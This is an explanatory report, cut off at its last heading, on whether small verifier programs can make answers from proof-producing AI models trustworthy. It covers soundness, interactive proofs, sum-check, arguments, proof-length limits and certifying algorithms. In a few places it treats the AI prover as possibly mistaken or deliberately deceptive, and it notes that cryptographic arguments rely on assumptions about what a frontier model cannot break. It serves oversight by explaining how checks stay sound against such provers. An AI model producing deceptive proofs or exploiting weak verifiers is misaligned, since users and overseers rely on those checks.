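# Can a simple verifier make a proof-producing AI model trustworthy on hard tasks?

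## What is a proof-producing model, and why might a small checker be enough?

A proof-producing model is an AI model that gives an answer together with a proof of it that a separate program can check. In most uses of AI models, a person gets only the answer and has to judge it by how plausible it looks or by how well the model has done on other questions. A proof lets the person run a short, fixed program on the answer and the proof, and rely on its result instead.

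The program that checks a proof can be far simpler than the model that produces it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof by running it through Lean's checker, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the checking, is a small piece of code that applies fixed logical rules and could never have found the proof itself.

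The idea predates language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys ordinary programs that output evidence for each result, and traces part of the field to a bug. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the software library LEDA, a drawing of a network with no crossing lines. Their program had reported that no such drawing existed. The published algorithm was correct, but their code had a mistake that took them some days to find. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check.

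### Prover and verifier

In the theory of proof systems, a *prover* gives an answer and tries to convince a *verifier* that it is correct. The verifier examines the answer and the proof, then accepts or rejects. In this report, the prover is usually an AI model and the verifier a small program. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) stresses that distrust underlies any such system, because a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof. The theory therefore assumes that the prover may be mistaken or dishonest, may have unlimited computing power, and may know exactly how the verifier works.

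Proofs come in two forms. A *certificate* is a proof that the prover sends in one piece, like a written proof in mathematics. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier also asks questions, chosen partly at random, which the prover must answer convincingly. Goldreich compares this to cross-examining a witness in court. A certificate is the special case of an interactive proof with no questions and no randomness.

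The verifier needs two properties. *Completeness* means that some honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer. *Soundness* means that no prover, however capable, can convince it of a wrong one, except with small probability. Neither property is enough alone, because a useless verifier could be sound by rejecting every answer or complete by accepting every answer.

The "small probability" comes from the random questions, since a lying prover may happen to be asked ones it can answer. The *soundness error*, written s, is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, whatever the prover does. Goldreich's definition allows an s of one half, but the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the whole exchange with fresh questions and accepting only if the prover passes every time. After k repetitions the error falls to 2^−k, so twenty rounds leave about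 one chance in a million. When the verifier only reads a certificate and asks no questions, the check need not involve chance, and s can be exactly zero.

### A proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without remainder. Suppose a model claims that the gcd of 212 and 159 is 53, and sends the integers 1 and −1 as its certificate. The example comes from Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The verifier makes three checks:

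- 212 = 4 × 53, so 53 divides 212.
- 159 = 3 × 53, so 53 divides 159.
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, so the two coefficients turn the inputs into the claimed answer.

All three come out right, and the verifier accepts.

The divisions show only that 53 is a common divisor. The coefficients show that there is no larger one. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53, so it cannot be larger than 53.

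The same argument works for any inputs a and b. Let g be the claimed answer, and let x and y be the coefficients, so that g = xa + yb. Any number d that divides both a and b also divides xa and yb, so it divides their sum, g. Every common divisor is therefore at most g, and if g also divides a and b, it is the greatest one. McConnell and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and this proof is the only mathematics a user has to accept.

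Different wrong answers fail different checks. If the prover claims 51, a division check fails, because 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If it claims 106 and sends the coefficients 2 and −2, the sum is correct, since 424 − 318 = 106, and 106 divides 212, but it does not divide 159. If it claims 1, both divisions pass, but no integer coefficients give 1, because 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53 and so is every integer combination of them. No false claim can pass all three checks, whatever certificate comes with it, so the soundness error is zero.

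The verifier does not find the gcd itself, so it contains no code for the usual method, the extended Euclidean algorithm. That algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on, keeping track of the coefficients along the way. The prover could run it, guess, or generate the digits with a neural network, and the verifier would still do two multiplications, one addition and two remainder calculations.

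The verifier does not rely on Bézout's result that suitable coefficients always exist. That result matters for completeness, because without it some correct answers might have no proof, but a user who has never heard of it can still rely on an acceptance. McConnell and colleagues make this point about certificates in general. They add that a simple checking program is not enough if the user cannot follow why the certificate proves the answer.

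The case for a small checker is that soundness covers every possible prover, so the prover's size, training and motives don't matter. We need to trust only a short lemma and a short program. McConnell and colleagues note that people may be able to prove such a program correct even when they can't do so for the program that finds the answers.

The gcd is an easy problem, and the verifier saves little work on it. Amit and colleagues insist that a verifier should need less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could ignore the prover and do the task itself. The arrangement is most useful when checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one.

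### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues turned this set-up into a definition for trained models. (The NeurIPS conference published the paper in 2025 under another title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.) The definition starts from a function F that fixes the correct answer F(x) for each input x, and a distribution μ over inputs, which stands for the questions that the model will meet in practice. Someone then writes a verifier V for F, by hand, and proves that its soundness error is at most s. The model P receives an input x, generates an answer y, and acts as the prover for its own answer. Its *verifiability* is the probability that V accepts:

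ver(P) = Pr[ V accepts (x, y) after interacting with P ], where x is a random draw from μ and y is P's answer to x.

The probability is taken over the choice of input, the randomness in the model's output and the verifier's random questions. A model is b-self-proving if its verifiability is at least b. The verifier stays fixed and checks each answer when the model is used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with most machine-learning work on provers and verifiers, which uses the verifier for training.

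F appears nowhere in the formula, and V needs no list of correct answers. High verifiability still implies high accuracy. Whenever V accepts, the answer is either correct or wrong, so

Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is correct] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong].

The probability that V accepts a correct answer cannot exceed the probability that the answer is correct. The probability that V accepts a wrong one cannot exceed s, because soundness caps the chance of acceptance at s for each wrong answer. If the verifiability is at least b, then b ≤ Pr[y is correct] + s, and so

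Pr[y is correct] ≥ b − s.

The gcd verifier's soundness error, s, is zero, so a model with a verifiability of 0.96 must be right on at least 96% of inputs. In *Lecture 13*, notes from an MIT course, Zhao and Kang (2026) write the same bound as 1 − δ − ε, where δ is the soundness error and ε is the share of cases in which the model fails to convince the verifier.

The basic definition allows one correct answer per input. For tasks with several correct answers, or where an approximate answer is good enough, Amit and colleagues add a measure of how far an answer is from correct, and a tolerance. Soundness then applies only to answers outside the tolerance, and completeness only to answers that are exactly right. The verifier may accept or reject an inexact answer within the tolerance.

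### Average accuracy and the answer in hand

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. That score is an average over test questions, so it suggests that the model gets about nine in ten such questions right, but Bob can't tell from it whether 42 is correct. The score is even weaker evidence if his question is unlike those in the benchmark. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, the slides for the same MIT course, distinguishes average-case trust in a model, which a test set can support, from worst-case trust, which concerns the user's specific input.

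Soundness is a worst-case guarantee, meaning it holds for every input and against every prover. A self-proving model combines this guarantee with an average-case property of its own.

| Property | Belongs to | Ranges over | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the model | an average over inputs | the answer is usually correct |
| Verifiability | the model, for a given verifier | an average over inputs | the verifier usually accepts the model's proof |
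| Completeness | the verifier | every input | some honest prover can prove the correct answer |
| Soundness | the verifier | every input and every prover | a wrong answer passes with probability at most s |

The number s limits the chance that the verifier accepts if the answer is wrong, but Bob wants to know the chance that the answer is wrong once the verifier has accepted. Averaged over inputs from μ, that chance is at most s/b, which is small when s is much smaller than b. But if s is 1% and the model convinces the verifier only 2% of the time, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Rerunning the model until something passes adds to the risk, because each try is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. After n tries, the chance that this has happened can approach n times s.

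Repeating the protocol can make s very small with little extra computation. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents act as the prover and every protocol has a soundness error of at most 2^−23, about one in eight million. Even with a thousand retries, the risk of accepting a false claim would be about one in eight thousand.

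### What a rejection means

A sound verifier can easily reject a correct answer, though it almost never accepts a wrong one. If the model in the gcd example had answered 53 but sent the coefficients 2 and −1, the verifier would have computed 424 − 159 = 265 and rejected a correct answer. As McConnell and colleagues point out, a failed check can mean that the answer is wrong or that only the certificate is bad, and the user has to set the answer aside either way.

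In practice, models often fail to prove things that are true. One small model that Amit and colleagues trained on the gcd task gave the right answer for 98.8% of inputs but proved its answer correct for only 60.3%, though better training later closed most of that gap. In Merlin-Bench, every case starts from a true claim, so every failure is a failure to prove something true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 62 of the 100 cases. Among the 40 cases with several rounds of questions, Shu and colleagues found eight in which it identified the right method but still failed. About 44% of its failed runs on those 40 cases included mistakes in following the protocol or in handling tools and time.

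So a rejection is weak evidence about whether the answer is correct. It means the user has no proof yet, and Amit and colleagues advise running the model again or finding a better one.

### Trust in the answer and trust in the model

An accepted proof supports one claim about one input, even if the model is usually wrong or was trained to deceive, because soundness doesn't depend on the prover. It doesn't support anything else in the model's output, such as a remark about what the numbers mean or code that came with the answer. A model that has just proved a thousand gcds may still get the next one wrong. If it offers no proof for that one, the earlier proofs only help estimate its verifiability, which is an average over similar inputs.

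Even for the single answer, the trust depends on three conditions, which the gcd example meets so easily that they are hard to notice.

The verifier has to check the right statement. Suppose a builder wants the largest square tile that will cover a floor of 212 by 156 centimetres without cutting, and types 159 instead of 156. The model answers 53 centimetres with a flawless proof, but the largest tile that fits the actual floor is 4 centimetres wide.

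The checker's algorithm and its implementation both have to be sound. The LEDA bug came from a faulty implementation of a correct algorithm, and a verifier can fail in the same way.

The proof also has to be short enough for the model to produce and the verifier to check. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists, but doesn't limit how much computing power that prover may need. For a pair of three-digit numbers, the whole proof is two small integers that a person can check by hand, while Alpöge's proof is too long for anyone to read.

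## How hard a task can a weak verifier check in principle?

Whether a short proof exists depends first on the question. Computer scientists classify questions by how fast the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. They call a procedure efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In this theory, a weak verifier is one that runs in polynomial time.

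### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an efficient verifier can check. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number N = 1,013,883,390,263,903 and the claim that it has a factor ending in 7. Finding the factors of a large number can take a very long time. But a prover who knows that N = 32,722,259 × 30,984,517 can send the two factors, and the verifier can check them with one multiplication.

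*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives a second example. A Hamiltonian path is a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. To prove that a network has one, the prover lists the nodes in order, and the verifier checks that none repeats and that each is linked to the next. A prover claiming that no such path exists has no comparable list to send. It could point out a missing link in every possible order, but even 20 nodes have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The class *coNP* contains the NP questions with their yes and no answers swapped, such as "Does this network have no Hamiltonian path?"

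Some "no" answers do have short certificates. To show that N has no prime factor ending in 3, the prover can send the same two factors as before. The verifier runs an efficient test to confirm that both are prime. A number has only one prime factorisation, so N has no other prime factors.

Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different classes, though nobody has proved it. The Hamiltonian path question is *NP-complete*, which means that every other question in NP can be translated efficiently into it. If every network without a path had a short certificate, then every "no" answer to an NP question would have one too, and the two classes would be equal. So if NP and coNP differ, some networks without a path have no short certificate in any format, and a more capable prover could not find one.

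A proof that NP differs from coNP would also show that P differs from NP, which would settle a better-known question. *P* is the class of questions that an efficient procedure can answer without help. Such a procedure answers "no" as easily as "yes", so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP too. But a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't show that NP differs from coNP, because every "no" answer could still have a short certificate that was hard to find.

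The difference between "yes" and "no" answers also appears in practice. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Anyone with the map data could check the route and add up its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months to show that no shorter round trip exists, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

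### What randomness and interaction add

Interactive proofs can establish some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. They need randomness, because if the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be a short certificate.

Wang describes an early protocol for proving that a number is not a square in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts, the squares of 1 to 6 are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 3 is not a square. To check this, the verifier secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends the prover r² on heads and 3r² on tails, and the prover has to say which way the coin fell.

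If 3 isn't a square, heads always produces 1, 2 or 4 and tails always produces 3, 5 or 6, so a capable prover can always identify the coin flip. Suppose the prover made the same claim about 2, which is a square because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. Heads and tails would both produce 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the prover could only guess the flip. A lying prover passes all m rounds with probability 2^−m.

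Anyone can list the squares modulo 7. If the modulus has many hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, there is no publicly known efficient way to tell whether a number is a square, but the verifier's part of the protocol still takes little computation.

### The sum-check protocol

This protocol handles one particular question, and it depends on hiding the result of the coin flip from the prover. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a much more general method, *sum-check*, in which the prover sees each random number as soon as the verifier has used it. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) describes it as a key component of many later proof systems.

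The verifier has to find the sum of a polynomial in several variables over all the ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With n variables, the sum has 2^n terms, far too many to add when n is large. In each round of the protocol, the prover and verifier remove one variable, until the verifier can do the rest alone.

Take the polynomial g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3y, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true total is 11. An honest run goes like this:

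1. The prover claims that the total is 11 and sends the polynomial 5X + 3. This is g(X,0) + g(X,1), the sum over y with x left open. The verifier checks that the polynomial has degree at most 1 and that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and computes 5 × 10 + 3 = 53. The prover now has to show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 53.
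3. The prover sends 20 + 13Y, which is g(10,Y). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 20 and 33, add up to 53.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and computes 20 + 13 × 5 = 85. It then works out g(10,5) itself, gets 20 + 50 + 15 = 85, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. It can't send 5X + 3, because the verifier would see that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It has to send a different line, such as 6X + 3. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, which here is at X = 0. When the verifier picks 10, the false line gives 63 instead of 53, and the prover now has to justify the 63. It might send 20 + 23Y, which passes the check because 20 + 43 = 63. At Y = 5 this gives 135, or 38 modulo 97, but the verifier computes g(10,5) = 85 and rejects.

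A false claim passes only if one of the two random numbers falls where the prover's false line meets the true one. The probability of this is at most 1/97 in each round, so the soundness error is at most 2/97, or about 2%.

The order of the messages matters because a prover that knew in advance that the first random number would be 10 could have sent 56X + 75. Modulo 97, the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 12, and at X = 10 the line equals 53, which is the true value. The prover could then have answered honestly, and the verifier would have accepted a false total.

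Garvía Bosshard and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the general theorem. For n variables, the soundness error is at most n times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the number system (97 here). They use the total degree, which is 2 here because of the term xy, so the bound is 4/97. They note that the highest degree in any single variable also works and gives a tighter bound. That degree is 1 here, so the bound becomes 2/97.

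The amount of work the verifier avoids grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. If no variable is raised to a power above 1 and the modulus is a prime near 2^61, the soundness error is below one in ten quadrillion.

Sum-check can also prove that something does *not* exist. Any question in NP can be translated efficiently into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the answer is "yes". The formula becomes a polynomial when 1 stands for true, 0 stands for false, 1 − x replaces "not x", and multiplication replaces "and". For example, "x or not y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)y. This polynomial equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other setting of the variables, so its sum over all settings is the number of solutions. The prover shows that there are none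 by proving that the sum is 0, using a modulus larger than 2^n so that a positive count can't look like zero. Every coNP question therefore has an interactive proof, whether or not it has short certificates.

### Shamir's theorem and its limits

Shortly afterwards Adi Shamir showed that the method works for every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win within n moves. The obvious certificate for a forced win would list a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent, and that list is usually far too long to send.

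Shamir proved that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where *IP* is the class of questions with such proofs. His protocol extends sum-check from sums to alternating conditions of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, …". Each condition would double the degree of the polynomials, so the protocol includes extra steps to keep it low.

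The equality also limits what a verifier can check. A computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. It can therefore answer any question that has an interactive proof. Some questions provably need more memory than that, so no single prover, however capable, can prove their answers to a polynomial-time verifier. One example is whether two search patterns match exactly the same texts, when the patterns can use an operator that means "twice in a row".

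Shamir's theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which an AI model does not have. Even in plain sum-check, an honest prover that computes its first message directly from the definition must add up about half of the 2^n terms. Wang identifies this as the protocol's main limitation in practice.

Shamir's theorem also applies only to questions with a complete mathematical definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem doesn't extend to computations that consult an oracle such as a human judge. A later section discusses this limit.

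### Proofs that an efficient prover can give

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a *doubly efficient* proof protocol, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier takes much less time than it would need to do the task itself.

The protocol represents the task as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers from input to output. The prover states the output. One run of sum-check reduces this claim to a claim about a random combination of the values in the layer before it. The next run moves back another layer, and so on until the remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the number of gates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers. For a circuit with a trillion gates in a thousand layers, this is far less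 work than evaluating every gate.

The verifier saves little work when each step of a long computation depends on the one before, because the circuit then has almost as many layers as gates. In 2016 Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum gave doubly-efficient proofs for long computations that use little memory. A computation cannot have such a proof if the memory it needs far exceeds the verifier's running time, by the same argument that shows IP is contained in PSPACE.

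Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, distinguish doubly-efficient proofs from program verification. In a doubly-efficient proof, the verifier takes the program as given and checks that the prover ran it correctly, not whether the program does what its user wants.

The prover also needs to do the task in polynomial time, but this limit can exclude the search for a proof or a factor, which may take longer. In the definition that Barak and colleagues use for NP questions, the honest prover receives the certificate as part of its input and only has to be efficient from there, so a model may have found the certificate through long search, training or luck.

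### Arguments: proofs that only a bounded prover cannot fake

A verifier can do even less work if the proof system only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power. Such a system is called an *argument*. A prover with unlimited power could get a false claim accepted.

Chen and colleagues trace a long line of such systems to Kilian and Micali, whose work in the 1990s gave very fast verification for any NP statement. Kilian's construction relies on *probabilistically checkable proofs*. As Woodcock and colleagues explain, a prover can rewrite any valid proof in a form that lets a verifier check it, with only a small chance of error, by looking at a constant number of places. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, so sending it whole would be expensive. The prover does this instead:

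1. It cuts the rewritten proof into pieces and applies a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string. It then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps going until a single short string is left. It sends this string to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks a few places at random.
3. The prover reveals the proof at those places, together with the hashes that connect them to the string it has already sent.
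4. The verifier recomputes these hashes and checks the revealed places.

The short string stops the prover from changing the proof after seeing the questions, as long as the prover can't find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than short strings. A prover with unlimited time would find one, so this is an argument and not a proof. Micali removed the back-and-forth by using the hash function to choose which places in the proof to check, so the prover can send everything at once.

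An argument that a certificate exists can be far shorter than the certificate itself. For example, "There is a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the kernel accepts within a given number of steps" is an NP statement, and Alpöge's 17 million lines are its certificate. In principle, a prover could replace those lines with an argument a tiny fraction of their length.

The saving depends on an unproved assumption. Barak and colleagues describe the assumptions behind cryptography as stronger versions of the conjecture that P differs from NP. AI models now help test these assumptions. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in late November 2026 that he was virtually certain AI laboratories had results that would break some of the cryptography in use, though he didn't know the details.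 On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said they had restricted access to such findings, which in their view pose no immediate threat to the public.

An attack that breaks one argument may not break another. A fast way to factor large numbers would not by itself let anyone find two inputs with the same hash, so Kilian's construction could survive it. But the soundness of an argument relies on the assumption that no prover with realistic resources can break the underlying cryptography. When the prover is a frontier AI model, that is an assumption about the model's own abilities, and the user can't test it by looking at the argument. Certificates and interactive proofs don't have this weakness because they are sound against every prover, including one that can break any cryptography.

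### How a weak proof language makes proofs longer

A verifier can also be simple in that it accepts only a few basic rules of reasoning. Such a verifier is easy to write and trust, but the proofs can become impossibly long.

*Resolution* is a standard example. It works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Its only rule lets the prover conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To show that a set of clauses has no solution, the prover applies this rule until it reaches a clause with no alternatives, which is a contradiction.

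The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes unless at least two share a hole. To express it in clauses, we use one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, meaning "this pigeon is in this hole". One group of clauses requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another forbids any two pigeons from sharing one. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person can easily see that the clauses contradict each other, because there are more pigeons than holes.

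In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of this contradiction needs exponentially many steps, at least c^n for some fixed c greater than 1. His result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. So no prover, however capable, can write a short resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle for large n.

Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that one extra rule removes the difficulty. In *extended resolution* the prover may also introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Cook used this to reduce the problem from n + 1 pigeons in n holes to n pigeons in n − 1 holes. The last pigeon is removed, and if another pigeon is in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon occupied. The new variables describe this smaller arrangement, which has no sharing if the original had none. Repeating the reduction eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which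 is impossible without sharing. The number of steps grows only about as fast as n^4.

The extra rule adds little to the checker and requires no more trust. A new variable can always take the value its definition gives it, so defining one can't introduce a contradiction.

Sum-check also avoids Haken's lower bound on the length of resolution proofs. For ten holes, the prover can show in 110 rounds that the number of solutions is zero, with an error probability below 2^−99 if the modulus is larger than 2^110. The messages are short, but the prover may need a very large calculation to produce them.

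In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that some efficiently checkable proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula if and only if NP equals coNP. The usual conjecture is that the two classes differ. If so, every efficiently checkable system, including extended resolution and anything stronger, has some unsatisfiable formulas with no short proofs.

In mathematics generally, using a stronger language can shorten proofs by more than any exponential. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that proofs in a system of arithmetic can become much shorter in the next stronger system, which also covers sets of the first system's objects. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of the weaker system have a shortest proof there that is longer than f(L), where L is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the stronger system.

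In 1971, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski published a short argument for a closely related result, that no computable function limits how much longer proofs can become when we remove an axiom that the remaining axioms cannot prove. Let T be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T cannot prove. If we add A to T as an axiom, "A or B" has a very short proof for any statement B. Suppose some computable function f did limit how much longer these proofs become without A. Then we could find out whether T proves "A or B" by checking every proof in T up to a known length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B, and no algorithm can decide in general what that system proves, so no such f exists.

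Adding an axiom can shorten proofs, but the user then has to believe that the axiom is true, which checking cannot establish. The checker can stay small, since a new axiom may add only one line to it. The best proof language for a proof-producing model is therefore usually stronger than the smallest possible one. For example, Lean's kernel is a short program, but its logic is strong enough for almost all of modern mathematics.

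### Is checking easier than finding?

People often justify using proofs by saying that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved a version of this claim in the 1930s. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, even though checking a given proof is mechanical.

Once we limit the length of the proof, it is only a conjecture that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The question "Does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP, since the proof itself serves as the certificate. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast the time needed to answer it must grow with n. If P equals NP, a computer could find such a proof in polynomial time, and the advantage of checking over finding would be much smaller than most people believe.

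Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on this conjecture, and they point in opposite directions. The first concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of the claim that finding solutions is hard. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions of such formulas in less than exponential time (UA.News, *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*). Ryan Williams, a colleague of Impagliazzo and Paturi, had long doubted the hypothesis and told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*).

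When the count is zero, a record of the algorithm's run also serves as a proof that the formula has no solution, and the length of that proof grows more slowly than exponentially. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that resolution proofs have exponential length for most random formulas of this kind with enough clauses. So the new algorithm must use some form of reasoning that resolution can't express briefly.

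In November, models at both companies proved that finding is hard in a restricted setting. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column, where each term is the product of the chosen entries. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of sum-check, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Anthropic's theorem is that any circuit that computes the permanent of an n × n table using only addition and multiplication needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

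A verifier can check the value of a permanent in polynomial time, because sum-check works for counting problems. That result is proved for ordinary computers, but computing the permanent has been proved hard only for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow notes that an ordinary computer might do things such circuits can't, and he considers a solution to P versus NP to be "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%. It had fallen from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed.

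Even if P differs from NP, the slogan is not true of every task. To check the sum of a list of numbers with certainty, the verifier has to read the whole list, and it could add up the numbers as it reads. The conjecture also implies nothing about an individual problem, because it concerns how difficulty grows over an infinite family of inputs. And checking that a solution is the best possible can take more work than finding it, as it did for the Swedish tour.

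In such cases a prover can still make a weaker claim that is easier to support. By June 2003, about eleven months before they proved Helsgaun's route the shortest, the researchers had shown that no round trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. His route was therefore at most 69 units longer than the shortest one, a gap of less than 0.01%. Eurasia Review recommends that practical systems report such a gap with their answer, so that users know how much better another answer could be.

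## Which hard tasks have proofs that are practical to make and check?

A proof that exists in theory may still be impractical. Its practicality depends on how much extra work the prover does to make it, how long it is, and how much time the verifier needs to check it. A June 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, set similar goals for programs that record proofs of their results. These proofs should add little to the running time and be easy to check, while still leaving no doubt about the result.

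### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate with every answer. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 such algorithms, including ones for the standard problems in an introductory course, such as finding shortest paths.

One example is the problem of splitting people into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If such a split exists, the split itself is the certificate. If none exists, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people in which each person is a rival of the next, such as Ann, Ben and Carl, who are all rivals. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

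The ordinary algorithm puts one person on the first team, that person's rivals on the second, their rivals on the first, and so on. If two rivals end up on the same team, the program traces back the steps that put them there, and those steps contain the odd ring. Producing the certificate takes little extra computation because the program has already done the work that the certificate records.

Other problems need a less direct check. Suppose a program has to find the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. A verifier could compare every point with every face of the shape, but that takes much longer than the best programs need to find the shape. McConnell and colleagues therefore have the program also put the points in order and, for each point that isn't a corner, list a few later points that surround it. The verifier checks each of these claims, and together they show that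 no point lies outside the shape.

McConnell and colleagues also prove that every deterministic program can output certificates with at most a constant-factor loss of speed, if someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. This result doesn't help with an AI model, which has no such proof. For many problems, nobody has found a natural certificate, and McConnell and colleagues describe designing one as an art.

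### Duality in linear programming

Solving a *linear program* means making a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Companies use linear programs to plan production and transport, often with thousands of variables.

Suppose a bakery earns €30 on each batch of bread and €20 on each batch of cake. It can bake four batches a day and sell at most three batches of bread. A prover claims that the highest daily profit is €110, from three batches of bread and one of cake. The verifier can easily confirm that this plan is allowed and earns €110, but it also needs proof that no other plan earns more.

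For this the prover sends one multiplier for each limit, here 20 and 10. The verifier multiplies and adds:

- 20 × (bread + cake) ≤ 20 × 4 = 80
- 10 × bread ≤ 10 × 3 = 30
- 30 × bread + 20 × cake ≤ 110

The left side of the last line is the profit, so no plan can earn more than €110.

In general, the task is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The multipliers form a vector y ≥ 0 with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. Then

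c·x ≤ yᵀAx ≤ y·b.

The first step uses x ≥ 0, and the second uses y ≥ 0 and Ax ≤ b. If the prover's x and y give the same value at both ends, x must be optimal. A harder theorem, strong duality, shows that such a y exists whenever there is an optimal x. As with the gcd, the user can rely on the certificate without knowing that theorem.

The proof contains one number, called a multiplier, for each limit, and the verifier reads through the problem once. Solvers usually find the multipliers along the way, so producing the proof takes little extra computation. The main difficulty is rounding, because fast solvers use approximate arithmetic and their two values rarely match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the solver also reports which variables and limits determine the solution, and the checker uses these to recompute the solution and the multipliers in exact fractions.

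When the variables have to be whole numbers, as in route planning, the multipliers still give a valid bound, but the best solution may not reach it. A prover can close the gap by splitting the problem into cases, such as routes that use a certain road and routes that don't, and proving a bound for each. David Applegate and colleagues used this method to certify that a round trip through 85,900 cities is as short as possible. But the certificate has to cover every case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

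### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

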